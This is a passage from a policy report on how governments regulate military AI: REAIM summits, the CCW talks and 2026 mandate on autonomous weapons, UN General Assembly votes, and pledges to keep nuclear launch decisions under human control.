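### Have armies changed their practices?

Afina's report contains the best available evidence of effects beyond signatures. Several governments told her that the first two REAIM documents had informed their national strategies. African governments reported the most change. Many of their strategies, or the first steps towards them, date from 2024 and 2025, and participants partly credited the 2024 regional consultations. Governments elsewhere described new guidelines for their armed forces, and some said that REAIM had influenced their legal reviews of weapons under Article 36.

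Participants also described good practices that they did not attribute to REAIM. One state had set up a unit within its armed forces to check that military AI complies with the law of war, and another had a framework for evaluating whether defence AI is trustworthy. At the regional level, Southeast Asian defence ministers adopted a joint statement on AI in early 2025, and a conference of defence ministers from the Americas had a working group on the responsible use of AI in October 2024.

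There are good reasons to be cautious about these reports. Governments were describing their own progress to the organisers of the process, and most of their claims are anonymous, so outsiders can't check them. South Korea and Spain, which both hosted summits, paid for Afina's study, and her institute advised the hosts. She also reports much criticism, which makes the study somewhat more credible. But the successes that governments described to her were mainly strategies, guidelines and committees, rather than decisions to cancel, delay or redesign weapons.

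Having a national policy may also lead governments to endorse the documents, rather than the other way around. Several governments told Afina that they could endorse them because they already had a policy. If governments with policies are the ones that sign, comparing signatories with other states would make the documents look effective even if they had changed nothing.

The national strategies that participants mentioned don't closely match the signatures either. They came from Azerbaijan, Egypt, Ghana, India, Kazakhstan, Kenya, the Philippines and Viet Nam, but only Ghana, Kenya and the Philippines are on Spain's list of endorsers. Some of the strategies cover AI in general rather than its military uses. The discussions may have influenced governments that did not sign, or governments everywhere may be writing AI strategies because the technology is spreading.

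There is even less evidence about the Declaration, which sets no deadline or format for the information its endorsers promised to release. Without regular reports that use the same headings, nobody can compare what Portugal and Bahrain have done, or tell whether either acted because of the Declaration.

### Shared practice or promises among the willing?

Supporters of these texts think that armies learn from working on the same problems, whether or not they have signed a treaty. In a small example from the 2025 consultations, participants worked through a fictional scenario in which they had to buy and use military AI. They concluded that if a program shows a commander an estimated "success rate" for an operation, the commander needs to know how the program defines success and what data it used. A defence ministry could require suppliers to provide that information in its next contract, whatever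 its position on banning autonomous weapons.

Governments that buy military AI may also have more influence than their size suggests. Most of the governments that Afina consulted expected to buy it from abroad rather than develop it. If several dozen of them asked for the same test results and training records, suppliers would have a commercial reason to provide them, even in countries that had not endorsed the Political Declaration or any summit document. But a buyer that urgently needs drones, or has only one willing seller, is unlikely to insist on these records. At the A Coruña summit, UNIDIR and the UN human rights office launched voluntary guidelines for companies, with help from Microsoft and Hitachi's American branch, among others (UNIDIR, 2026).

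Critics reply that voluntary texts influence those who already agree with them. Some participants in the consultations complained that each state can apply the documents as it likes, and that the documents set the same expectations for countries that develop advanced AI as for those that can't. The summits' record gives the critics more support, because first China and then the United States stopped endorsing the documents as they moved from general principles towards practical steps. The change of American president probably explains much of that, but neither of the two leading developers of military AI has endorsed the most practical document.

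The governments taking part don't agree on what "responsible" means. Some told Afina that the talks should focus on preventing AI from making weapons more lethal. Others thought that, given how wars are now fought, a responsible government has to develop and use military AI, as long as it respects the law. Both groups can endorse a document that calls for testing and training. But they would disagree about whether an army that follows it and then buys ten thousand autonomous drones has shown restraint.

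The evidence so far favors the supporters' case on allies and smaller states, some of which say they have started writing rules they did not have before. This gain is modest but useful, because their armies will buy a lot of AI and have little experience testing it. There is no comparable evidence that the texts have limited what China or Russia builds, and the United States has become less willing to promote them.

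Kenya will host the next summit, the first in Africa. Its technology envoy, Philip Thigo, wants the summit to help countries build practical safeguards, according to The Standard's *Kenya to host global military AI Summit, a first for Africa*. Capital FM's *Kenya to host global military AI summit in Nairobi in 2027* (2026) mentions national capabilities and institutional preparedness as priorities. A Kenyan host may weaken the complaint that the process belongs to the West, but it won't satisfy the many governments that told Afina they would rather hold formal talks at the UN, where every state has a seat and the rules of procedure are clear. Some of these governments can't afford to send experts to both the summits and the UN talks.

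## What have the United Nations talks on military AI achieved?

Governments discuss military AI at the UN in two places. In Geneva, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014. In New York, the General Assembly has voted on the subject every year since 2023. Neither forum has produced a binding rule. The CCW parties, including the United States, Russia and China, have agreed on a description of the weapons and some general principles, and have set a 2028 deadline for turning these into some kind of instrument.

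### Twelve years of talks in Geneva

The CCW parties held informal expert meetings in 2014, 2015 and 2016 and then set up a Group of Governmental Experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Every party can take part in the group, which decides by consensus. In 2019 it agreed on eleven guiding principles, none of which requires a government to give up a weapon. Among other things, the principles affirm that the law of war applies fully to autonomous weapons and that people remain responsible for using them, because accountability cannot pass to a machine.

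In 2023 the parties gave the group the harder task of formulating "a set of elements of an instrument" without deciding what kind of instrument. An element might be a definition, a prohibition or a rule about testing. Leaving the legal form open allowed opponents of a treaty to help write the elements. The group met for 30 days over the next three years and worked from a single draft, which its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, kept revising.

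Other CCW business suffered in the meantime. After the 2024 dispute with Russia over observers, the 2025 annual meeting lasted only 31 minutes. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, the meeting's Ugandan president took the job on the understanding that it would be short. Delegates skipped the general debate and set the dates for 2026.

### What the experts agreed in September 2026

The CCW Group of Governmental Experts adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Its most concrete result is a "working characterization" of autonomous weapons, which negotiators can use without treating it as a final legal definition. Under an earlier draft, the group's *Rolling Text* (2025), a weapon that finds and attacks targets by itself fits the characterization even if an operator has set the parameters of those targets in advance.

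Shortly before the group adopted the final version, In den Bosch said that it defines these weapons by what they are capable of doing, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. The group had considered defining them by their purpose or main function and decided against it. A drone that can attack on its own therefore counts even if its maker sells it for reconnaissance. Otherwise, an army could avoid the definition by describing almost any armed drone as something else.

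He also distinguished targets that people select from targets that the machine selects. If an officer spots a column of six tanks and launches missiles that divide the six among themselves, the officer has selected the group, so the missiles seem to fall outside the description. If the officer instead tells the missiles to attack any tank they find in a valley, the missiles select which tanks to hit, and the description covers them.

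The governments also agreed that armies need "control and human judgment" to comply with the law of war when they use such weapons, and that people must be able to understand a weapon's likely effects in different circumstances. But to get consensus, the group dropped several stricter passages. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting the following week, records many regrets.

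Norway had wanted a person to authorise any major change to a weapon's mission or targets. Under such a rule, a drone sent to attack radars could not switch to trucks by itself. Ireland regretted that the text no longer required a new legal review after an army modifies a weapon. Without that requirement, an army could review a drone once and later add software that recognises new kinds of targets. Norway, Ireland and Brazil had also wanted the text to call for reliable and predictable weapons, and for investigators to be able to trace what a weapon did. Austria complained that a few delegations, which it did not name, had brought fundamental changes at the last minute.

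Some governments agreed to the remaining text only because they read it narrowly. Before the adoption, Türkiye said it understood "must" in the text to mean obligations that a state already has. It added that the group's work should not be a step towards a binding instrument. Russia accepted the need for human control but wanted each state to decide what form it takes. On that reading, a government could call almost any arrangement human control, and nobody could use the agreed text to show that it was wrong.

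### Banning some weapons and regulating the rest

Most supporters of new rules want a "two-tier" approach, which would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the others. The ICRC (2026) proposed a rule for each tier in a paper for the experts' last session.

It wants to prohibit systems that armies design or use to target people directly. This would rule out a drone that searches a street for armed men and attacks anyone it classifies as one. The prohibition would protect soldiers as well as civilians, so it would go further than the existing law of war, which usually allows attacks on enemy soldiers. It would also weaken an army that uses its drones mainly against infantry, as both sides in Ukraine often do.

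In the second tier, the ICRC would allow other autonomous weapons to attack only "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and incoming missiles, which are military however they are used. A ship could keep a gun that automatically shoots down missiles. A bridge or a farmer's lorry can become a lawful target only because of how an army is using it at the time, which would be much harder for software to judge.

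Governments disagree most about what belongs in the first tier. If it contains only weapons that no army could use lawfully, it mainly repeats existing law. Brazil thought the September text did not do even that, because it did not recognise the existing prohibition on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate or limit. France and Spain were more satisfied and said the text follows the two-tier structure. The ICRC said bans on unpredictable weapons and on those that target people both had broad support in the group. It argued that governments should settle these bans in treaty negotiations instead of using them as a reason to delay.

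### What governments wanted next

By August 2026 more than 70 states had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' draft, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups. Of these, 66 were parties to the CCW, a bare majority of its 128 members. At the experts' last session, Brazil spoke for 47 states in favour of negotiations, in a statement coordinated with Norway and Ireland, and Algeria did the same for the African parties. Seven states, four of them Western, then formally proposed negotiations to the Review Conference. Campaigners asked for a faster timetable, and Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) called for a protocol within a year.

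The EU members that spoke in September agreed that the CCW was the right forum and that the work should produce a result, but some wanted to move faster than others. Austria and Ireland said that another round of discussion would be useless. France was willing to negotiate, but would also accept a different mandate if everyone could support it. Germany wanted to work towards a "meaningful instrument" and did not specify whether it should be legally binding. France and Germany had circulated a paper with Belgium and Singapore that set out options ranging from continuing the existing talks to negotiating an instrument. This gave hesitant governments something to discuss, but also showed them a way to avoid negotiations.

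Norway and Switzerland wanted negotiations and proposed, as a compromise, an instrument that could combine binding rules with voluntary guidelines. The United Kingdom asked for a mandate with broad support and did not call for a treaty. Its position was closer to those of Japan and South Korea, which stressed keeping the major military powers involved.

Singapore made the best case for waiting. It said it shared the hope for binding rules, but that a treaty would hardly be effective if the states most capable of building autonomous weapons stayed outside it. However, waiting for those states lets them decide how long the delay lasts. Russia told the same meeting that it saw no convincing argument for any new restriction, and that autonomous weapons had large humanitarian advantages. It is not clear that more time would change Russia's position.

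### The mandate of November 2026

The Seventh Review Conference opened on 16 November 2026 and ended early on 21 November after overnight talks. Anews reported that the conference gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal status, including whether it should become a binding protocol. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, said the work would clarify which weapons states can prohibit under the law of war and which they can only regulate.

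This is a stronger mandate than the one from 2023. The group must now write an instrument instead of the elements of one, and it must address the instrument's legal form, which the old mandate excluded. But governments will still decide by consensus, so a state that refused to commit to a binding treaty in 2026 can keep taking part in the talks and refuse again in 2028 without having lost anything.

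Much of the final argument was about whether to use the verb "negotiate". Some delegations would not accept it, Thöni told reporters, so the parties settled on a softer word, which Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* gives as "develop" and CNA as "elaborate". The softer word does not rule out a treaty. In 2019 the General Assembly set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the Assembly adopted a binding one five years later. In that case, however, governments had decided at the start to write a convention.

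Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. She acknowledged that the mandate fell short of the binding treaty that Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted by the end of 2026. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down". Both descriptions are fair. The parties have never before agreed to write an instrument on autonomous weapons, but it took them more than a decade to agree to this, and most of them would have liked to start there.

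The conference also failed to carry out its routine review of how states implement the existing convention. Nakamitsu was disappointed that procedural disagreements had prevented the review at a time when conflicts and civilian casualties are increasing.

### Who prevented negotiations?

Published accounts agree that Russia and the United States both opposed a binding commitment, but they assign blame differently. LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), a Ukrainian article based on reporting by The Guardian, says that Russia obstructed stricter limits by dragging out the talks, while the United States merely failed to support binding rules. CNA likewise reports that advocacy groups blamed obstruction largely on Russia. The Swiss broadcaster RTS, cited by Yeni Şafak, named the two countries together as opponents, while Thöni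 did not name any opponents.

The differences are partly about what counts as blocking. Russia has a record of using procedure to block work. At the preparatory meeting in September, for example, it rejected work on explosive weapons in populated areas, insisting that the conference could discuss new subjects only if everyone already agreed to them. The United States argued about substance and was polite about the process. But because decisions required consensus, a quiet refusal from the United States would have been enough to stop a negotiating mandate even if Russia had accepted one.

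Other governments had doubts too. Türkiye opposes a binding instrument, and India had asked for more time to deliberate and warned against stigmatising new technology. Governments that share these doubts can let Russia object for them. Because the parties did not vote, the outcome does not show how many others would have objected if Russia and the United States had agreed.

### Why the United States resists UN rules

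The United States already opposed a treaty under President Biden, before the second Trump administration. According to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024), a General Assembly resolution in December 2024 did not start treaty negotiations because a few states, "notably the United States", vigorously opposed doing so.

The United States mainly argues that the law of war already governs these weapons and that governments should first work out how it applies. At the September meeting, the American delegate praised the experts' text but said they had needed more time on that question and on when an army should review a weapon it has modified. The delegate proposed a mandate of several years with more meetings, and smaller groups for legal and technical questions. States would also voluntarily tell each other how they comply with the law, which would build confidence and show negotiators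 how practice was changing.

This argument has some force, because rules that governments write before they understand a technology can be too broad or too easy to evade. But it also weakens the claim that existing law is enough. If experts from dozens of governments need several more years to agree on what the law requires of an autonomous weapon, a commander in the field is unlikely to know either. Guidelines could settle many of these questions without a treaty. The main advantage of a treaty would then be that a new government could not drop it as easily as the United States seems to have dropped its own Political Declaration.

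American officials have also argued for years that autonomy can protect civilians, because a weapon that recognises its target may miss less often than one that flies to a set of coordinates. That may be true of some weapons, and it is a reason to regulate those weapons, as the two-tier approach would, instead of banning them. It is less persuasive as an objection to all binding rules.

The Trump administration objects to UN control of AI in general, but it joined the consensus in Geneva in both September and November 2026. It probably did so because it has a veto in the CCW, whereas in New York it has only one vote among 193.

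### The General Assembly votes

Austria and more than forty other states proposed the first resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023. It asked UN Secretary-General António Guterres to collect governments' views in a report. The First Committee approved it by 164 votes to 5, with Russia and India voting against and China abstaining, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. No Western government opposed it or abstained, and nd's *Große Mehrheit gegen Kampfroboter* lists Germany and the United States among its supporters.

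The 2024 resolution arranged informal consultations in New York, open to every UN member, and 96 states attended them in May 2025. The 2025 resolution called on the CCW parties to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiation". Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) expresses disappointment that it did not arrange further consultations. In October 2026 the committee approved another resolution with 163 votes in favour, which the ICRC describes as a call to negotiate an instrument.

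Support stayed at about the same level while the texts moved from asking for a report to asking for negotiations, which is more telling than the change from 156 to 163 votes. A difference that small does not show growing support. The UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) shows that the same resolution received 156 votes in committee on 6 November 2025 and 164 in the full Assembly on 1 December. Governments did not change their minds in those three and a half weeks, but small delegations sometimes miss a vote.

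A separate set of resolutions covers military AI in general, including software that only advises a commander. Only North Korea and Russia opposed the first one when the committee voted on it in 2024, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. In 2025 the full Assembly adopted the next one by 167 votes to 5, and the United States joined Russia, North Korea, Israel and Burundi in voting against.

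| | Autonomous weapons, 2023 (committee) | Autonomous weapons, 2025 (full Assembly) | Military AI, 2025 (full Assembly) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | For | Against | Against |
| United Kingdom, France | For | For | For |
| Germany, Canada, Australia | For | For | For |
| Austria, Ireland, New Zealand | For | For | For |
| Poland | For | Abstained | For |
| All states (for, against, abstaining) | 164, 5, 8 | 164, 6, 7 | 167, 5, 5 |

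Britain and France vote with most of Europe on these questions, though not on AI in nuclear command. The American position has changed most. Before 2025 the United States opposed a treaty but supported resolutions that only called for talks, and now it votes against those resolutions too.

The 2025 resolution on military AI led to a three-day meeting in Geneva in June 2026. Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, describes it as the first meeting on the subject under UN auspices. Governments and non-governmental organisations compared views on opportunities, risks and proposals for rules. The meeting could not make recommendations because the General Assembly had asked only for a factual summary of the discussion.

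### What a large majority can change

A vote of 163 states makes it harder for opponents to claim that only campaigners care about autonomous weapons. Foreign ministries can use it in arguments with their own defence ministries, and it shows the expert group what most governments expect by 2028. Western governments that want a treaty can also cite the votes as evidence that the idea has support outside the West, including from Brazil, the Philippines and Sierra Leone.

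The number is a weaker guide to how much these governments would give up. More than twice as many states voted for the 2026 resolution as had declared themselves ready to negotiate that August. A country gives up little by voting for a resolution, particularly if it has no autonomous weapons and doesn't plan to build any. Some of the 163 may also want negotiations only in the CCW, where the great powers can block a result that other states would find awkward too.

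Article 8 of the CCW, which Panama raised in September, lets a majority of the parties call a special conference to consider a new protocol. The 66 parties that say they are ready to negotiate would be just enough to call one. But they could not expect to outvote Russia there, because the parties would probably insist on consensus, as they always have.

The General Assembly offers a way around the veto. In March 2013, Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates exports of conventional weapons. Its supporters took the text to the Assembly, which adopted it a few days later by 154 votes to 3. China did not support the treaty at first but joined in 2020, so a text adopted by majority can eventually attract a major power. Russia has never signed. The United States voted for the treaty and signed it but never ratified it, and President Trump announced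 in 2019 that it would not.

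## What has been agreed about keeping nuclear weapons under human control?

No government openly argues that a machine should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The United States, the United Kingdom and France promised in 2022 to keep people in control of that decision and of the main steps leading up to it. The United States and China agreed on a narrower statement in 2024. Both are political commitments, and governments have found it much harder to agree on a general rule. When the UN General Assembly voted on one in December 2025, none of the nine nuclear-armed states supported it.

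### From the first warning to the launch order

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) involves many people and machines, and a promise of human control may cover only some of them. The table below shows, in simplified form, how the United States would respond to a missile attack.

| Step | What happens | What AI could do |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Infrared satellites see the heat of rocket engines, and radars pick up the missiles some minutes later | Tell a launch apart from sunlight, fires or space debris |
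| Assessment | Officers judge whether the warning is real and where the missiles are heading | Combine sensor data with other intelligence and estimate the chance of an attack |
| Options | Commanders tell the president which responses are ready | Draw up target lists, predict results and rank the responses |
| Decision | The president alone chooses whether to use nuclear weapons, and how | Take the decision if nobody can reach the president |
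| Order | Staff confirm the president's identity with a code and send an encrypted order | Find a working communication link and detect hackers |
| Launch | Crews in silos, submarines and bombers check the order and fire | Fire without a crew |

A missile from Russia would take about half an hour to reach the United States, and one launched from a submarine near the coast would take perhaps half as long. The first three steps use up part of that time, so the president might have less than ten minutes to decide.

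A promise that a human will make the decision covers only the fourth step. Software could classify the sensor data, estimate the chance of an attack and rank one response first without breaking that promise, as long as the president made the final choice. Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet duty officer in 1983, doubted his computer's warning partly because it showed only five missiles, far too few for an American first strike. If a program had combined the satellite data with other intelligence and given him a single probability, he might not have noticed anything odd.

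Even a very accurate program can mislead an officer, because real attacks are so rare. Suppose that a program recognises 99 percent of real attacks and mistakes 1 percent of harmless events for attacks, and that one event in 10,000 is a real attack. (These numbers are invented, and the real rate is surely lower.) Among a million events, the program would report 99 of the 100 real attacks, but also 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless events. Only 99 of its 10,098 alarms, or about 1 percent, would be real. An officer who knows only that the program is "99 percent accurate" could easily think that an alarm has a 99 percent chance of being real.

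Armies deal with this problem by checking one type of sensor against another. If a second, independent program with the same error rates analyzes radar data and also reports an attack, the chance that the attack is real rises to about 50 percent. But two programs trained on the same simulated attacks may make the same mistakes, in which case the second alarm adds very little evidence.

This is a realistic worry, because such software would have little real data to learn from. RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, warned in January 2026 that a system might do well in simulations but struggle in actual operations. An adversary could also tamper with the training data so that the software ignores certain threats, perhaps without anyone noticing until a crisis.

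AI could also make a mistaken launch less likely by recognising false alarms that tired officers miss, or by processing sensor data fast enough to give the president a few more minutes to think. RSIS, however, expects faster analysis to leave less time for deliberation and diplomacy. The effect probably depends on whether commanders use the minutes they save to check the warning or to respond sooner.

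The Soviet Union came closest to automating the decision to launch nuclear weapons, with a system called Perimeter that it built in the 1980s. By most accounts, leaders had to switch it on during a crisis. If it then detected nuclear explosions and lost contact with the high command, it gave a few officers in a bunker the authority to launch. Because an officer would still have made the final decision, Perimeter could arguably have satisfied a promise to keep a human in the launch decision, even though that officer would have had almost no information beyond what the machine supplied.

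### What governments promised between 2022 and 2024

The United States, the United Kingdom and France made the broadest promise in a joint paper for the NPT conference of August 2022. They promised to keep "human control and involvement" in every action critical to "informing and executing" a decision about using nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends the promise beyond the decision itself to warning and advice.

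However, the three governments did not define "critical" or "involvement". An officer who has thirty seconds to confirm a program's conclusion counts as involved, even if she has no chance of spotting a mistake. The promise rules out a warning system with nobody in it, but each government can decide how much its staff must check for themselves.

Two of the three, the United States and Britain, also made their own promises in 2022. The American review of nuclear policy that October repeated the joint wording almost exactly and promised to keep a human "in the loop". Britain said in its policy on military AI that it would keep its nuclear weapons under human political control at all times, whatever AI it used in its strategic systems. None of these promises ruled out using AI in NC3. General Anthony Cotton, who then led the American nuclear forces, said in October 2024 that AI would help commanders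 make decisions but must never make those decisions for them.

The United States then tried to extend the Western promise to all states. Its February 2023 draft of the Political Declaration said, in the same words as the joint paper, that states should maintain human control over nuclear decisions, but the clause was gone by November. Removing it probably made it easier to win support, because most of the governments that the United States hoped would endorse the Declaration had no nuclear weapons, and some of them disliked any text that seemed to accept that others might use theirs.

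The clause appeared again in September 2024, in the *Blueprint for Action* from the Seoul summit. To reassure critics of nuclear weapons, the drafters added that the clause was without prejudice to the goal of a world free of such weapons. Many governments without nuclear weapons eventually accepted the wording, but China did not.

In May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department official, publicly asked China and Russia to match the Western promise. China did so in part on 16 November 2024, when President Biden and President Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This wording doesn't cover the actions that inform the decision, so either country could automate its warning and analysis without contradicting it. The statement also includes no definition of control and no way to check that either country maintains it.

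The Lima statement probably required little of China, because there is no sign that Xi wanted to let a computer decide whether to use nuclear weapons. It still matters because it is a rare case in which the United States publicly asked a rival to adopt a norm on military AI and the rival agreed to part of it within months. Russia has made no similar statement with the United States, although its published nuclear doctrine reserves the decision for the president.

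Congress gave the principle some legal backing in December 2024. In the annual defence act, it declared as American policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the requirement that people act to carry out the president's decision. The policy statement sets no penalty, but a president cannot cancel it by announcement, which makes it somewhat firmer than the international promises. A stricter bill from April 2023 would have denied federal money for any autonomous system that could launch nuclear weapons without meaningful human control, but Congress did not pass it.

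| Text | Who supported it | What people must control |
|---|---|---|
| Joint paper, 2022 | United States, United Kingdom, France | Actions critical to informing and carrying out the decision |
| Draft Political Declaration, February 2023 | United States, which removed the clause by November | The same |
| *Blueprint for Action*, September 2024 | About 60 states, without China | The same |
| Biden–Xi statement, November 2024 | United States, China | The decision itself |
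| US defence act, December 2024 | US Congress | Carrying out the president's decision |
| General Assembly resolution 80/23, December 2025 | 118 states, none with nuclear weapons | NC3 systems as a whole |

### The General Assembly's demand

Mexico led the effort to turn these scattered promises into a UN resolution. The United Nations library's record of the draft lists the other original sponsors as Austria, Malta, El Salvador, Kazakhstan and Kiribati. Of the six, only Austria and Malta are Western. Kazakhstan and Kiribati have their own reasons to care about nuclear weapons, since the Soviet Union tested hundreds in Kazakhstan, and Britain and the United States tested weapons on an island that now belongs to Kiribati.

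The outcome was resolution 80/23, the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). It has four working paragraphs:

1. The Assembly demands human control and oversight of NC3 systems, including those that contain AI, until states eliminate nuclear weapons altogether.
2. It urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies confirming this and confirming that the systems will not start a decision to use nuclear weapons by themselves. These states should also voluntarily tell other governments how they carry out the policies, as far as national security allows.
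3. It asks governments to develop common understandings and confidence-building measures, such as exchanging information.
4. It puts the subject on the Assembly's agenda for 2026.

The introduction quotes the Biden–Xi statement and the longer Western wording. It credits the longer wording only to France and the United Kingdom, although the United States had joined them in 2022.

The Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United States, the United Kingdom, France, Russia, Israel and North Korea voted against, as did Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. China, India and Pakistan abstained.

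The Assembly also voted separately on two parts of the text, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025). A passage in the introduction on the technical weaknesses of AI passed by 104 to 7, with 47 abstentions. The paragraph that put the subject on the 2026 agenda passed by 104 to 8, with 44 abstentions. The Assembly did not vote separately on the first paragraph, which concerns human control, so the nine votes against the whole text do not show how many governments opposed that principle.

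The United States, Britain and France were the only Western governments to vote against the resolution on AI. Switzerland and New Zealand voted in favour, as Austria and Malta presumably did. It is unusual for so few Western governments to oppose a nuclear resolution. In the same session, 50 states, mostly Western countries and their allies, voted against an Indian resolution on reducing nuclear danger, which passed with almost the same number of votes in favour as the AI text. America's allies are evidently willing to oppose UN texts on nuclear weapons, but apart from Britain and France they abstained on the AI text or voted for it.

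### Why three states rejected a principle they profess

France explained the vote on behalf of all three governments on 31 October 2025, after the First Committee approved the draft. France's *Explanation of vote* (2025) describes the NPT as the foundation for reaching a world without nuclear weapons. According to RSIS, the three governments said they could not support the text on AI because it did not reflect the technology's potential benefits for NC3.

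They are right about the Assembly's text, which mentions possible benefits only for disarmament, such as better ways to verify it, and does not mention catching false alarms. But other governments shared this concern and did not vote against the text. The United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), an automatic transcript, shows that Switzerland also wanted more on how AI might reduce the risk of nuclear war, but voted in favour. Japan abstained because it wanted a better balance between risks and opportunities. India also abstained, saying that AI could have positive effects in NC3 and that nobody should stigmatise a whole technology.

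Switzerland also thought the passage on malfunction and intrusion confused the problems of AI with those of computers in general, and might exaggerate the danger by implying that an AI error could directly cause a nuclear incident. It has a point, since several people stand between a faulty warning and a launch. But they can only help if they have the time and information to question the warning, and the resolution's supporters fear AI will reduce both.

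The scope of the demand may have troubled the nuclear powers more than the missing benefits did. The 2022 promise covers only "critical" actions, while the Assembly demanded human control over the systems as a whole. On a strict reading, a satellite that automatically filters out reflected sunlight before an officer sees the data might break the rule. The three governments could still have voted in favour and explained that they read the paragraph narrowly, as some states did when they accepted the text on autonomous weapons in Geneva.

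Secrecy is another possible reason, because a country that describes how its staff check a warning also tells its enemies how to deceive them. But the Assembly made this reporting voluntary and allowed an exception for national security, so a government could comply by publishing one paragraph of policy, roughly as Britain had already done.

The American vote also fits the Trump administration's wider hostility to UN rules on AI. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that the administration described the general resolution on military AI as a step towards a "global governance regime". Such hostility cannot explain why Britain and France voted against the nuclear text, because both supported the general resolution. RSIS suggests that the nuclear powers wanted to prevent new expectations about their behaviour, even non-binding ones. This seems the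 most convincing explanation for the British and French votes, since both governments accept the principle of human control when they write it themselves but not when states without nuclear weapons demand it.

If that is right, Mexico could not have won them over by redrafting. Egypt, which voted in favour, regretted that the sponsors had given up much of their original ambition in order to find common ground, and that the nuclear-weapon states had "still elected to turn their back".

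The other nuclear powers gave varied reasons. Russia said the nuclear-weapon states should discuss the subject among themselves before the General Assembly did. China gave reasons similar to those of the three Western powers but only abstained. Pakistan complained that the text ignored dangers from AI outside NC3, and differences in how nuclear-armed states manage their systems and what they publish about them.

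The United States, Britain and France missed a chance to put pressure on Russia by voting against the text, though their votes do not show that they have abandoned human control. If the three had voted in favour, only Israel, North Korea and three states without nuclear weapons would have joined Russia in opposing it. China would have had to explain why it was abstaining on a principle that its president had endorsed a year earlier. No result of a 2026 vote on the same subject seems to have been widely reported by early December, so the 2025 count remains the best guide to governments' positions.

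### Dropped from the NPT draft in 2026

The NPT review conference of April and May 2026 gave states another chance to agree on the principle. Its president, Do Hung Viet of Viet Nam, included human control of nuclear weapons in his first draft of the final document. According to Sethi and Samudra, the idea had unusually broad support. The Non-Aligned Movement, a group of about 120 mostly developing countries, backed some version of it, as did Mexico, Indonesia, Switzerland and South Korea. Cambodia stressed that no state can delegate the decision to use a nuclear weapon to an automated system.

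Russia objected that the reference was unnecessary, and Viet removed it. According to the United Nations summary of the conference, his fourth revision also left out a passage on the "entanglement" of conventional and nuclear forces. For example, the same satellite may warn of nuclear missiles and guide conventional operations. An AI system built for conventional war could then feed information into nuclear decisions, but a promise about nuclear weapons might not cover it. The revision instead encouraged states to discuss both the risks and the benefits of new technologies, which is closer to what the Western nuclear powers had wanted from the General Assembly.

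Russia's two objections leave little room for agreement. In 2025 it said it was too early to discuss human control, because the nuclear-weapon states had not yet done so. In 2026, at a conference that all five of those states attended, it said there was no need to mention human control.

Sethi and Samudra conclude that the nuclear-armed states as a group want to leave the question of human control open so they can use it in bargaining. Their evidence is thin, since they name only Russia as objecting. But Arms Control Today reports that the five worked together to remove specific commitments on their nuclear weapons from the draft, so the others may have welcomed the deletion. The United States later said it had been prepared to accept the fourth revision, which no longer mentioned human control.

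Supporters of the test ban kept their language in the same draft, which the conference never adopted. They were probably able to keep it there because they could point to a treaty and decades of earlier agreements, while human control of nuclear weapons had no such history in the NPT.

### India's statement and the call of December 2026

On 19 October 2026, India's representative, Manish Tewari, told the First Committee that India supports the principle that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, according to News India Times (2026). This is close to India's position a year earlier, when it explained its abstention by saying that humans would take such decisions but that AI in NC3 needed further discussion, although the newspaper presents the new statement as a sharp warning about AI. Like the Biden–Xi statement, India's principle covers the decision but not the warnings or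 advice behind it.

India, a nuclear-armed state outside the NPT, has now stated twice that humans must decide on using nuclear weapons, without any agreement requiring it to do so. At least five of the nine nuclear-armed states have therefore publicly accepted this principle: the United States, the United Kingdom, France, China and India. They have not accepted a common text, and only the three Western states have extended the principle to the actions that inform the decision.

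The most recent appeal came from states that want to abolish nuclear weapons. On 4 December 2026, the 75 parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons called on all nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control. They warned that AI in command and early-warning systems could increase the risks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use, urges nuclear nations to ensure* (2026).

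The nuclear-armed states stayed away from the meeting. Japan and the members of NATO did not attend even as observers, according to the Japanese news agency Jiji Press, although Germany and Norway had observed the treaty's first two meetings. Had these allies attended, they might have taken the demand to the American, British and French governments.

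## Do Western governments keep to the rules they propose?

Western governments ask other armies to test military AI, train the people who use it and hold commanders responsible for it. Their own conduct is easiest to examine in the United States, where the Pentagon publishes its main rule on autonomous weapons. That rule still seems to be in force, but the Pentagon discloses little about how it applies the rule. The rule also doesn't cover the targeting software that American forces used against Iran in 2026.

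### What Directive 3000.09 requires

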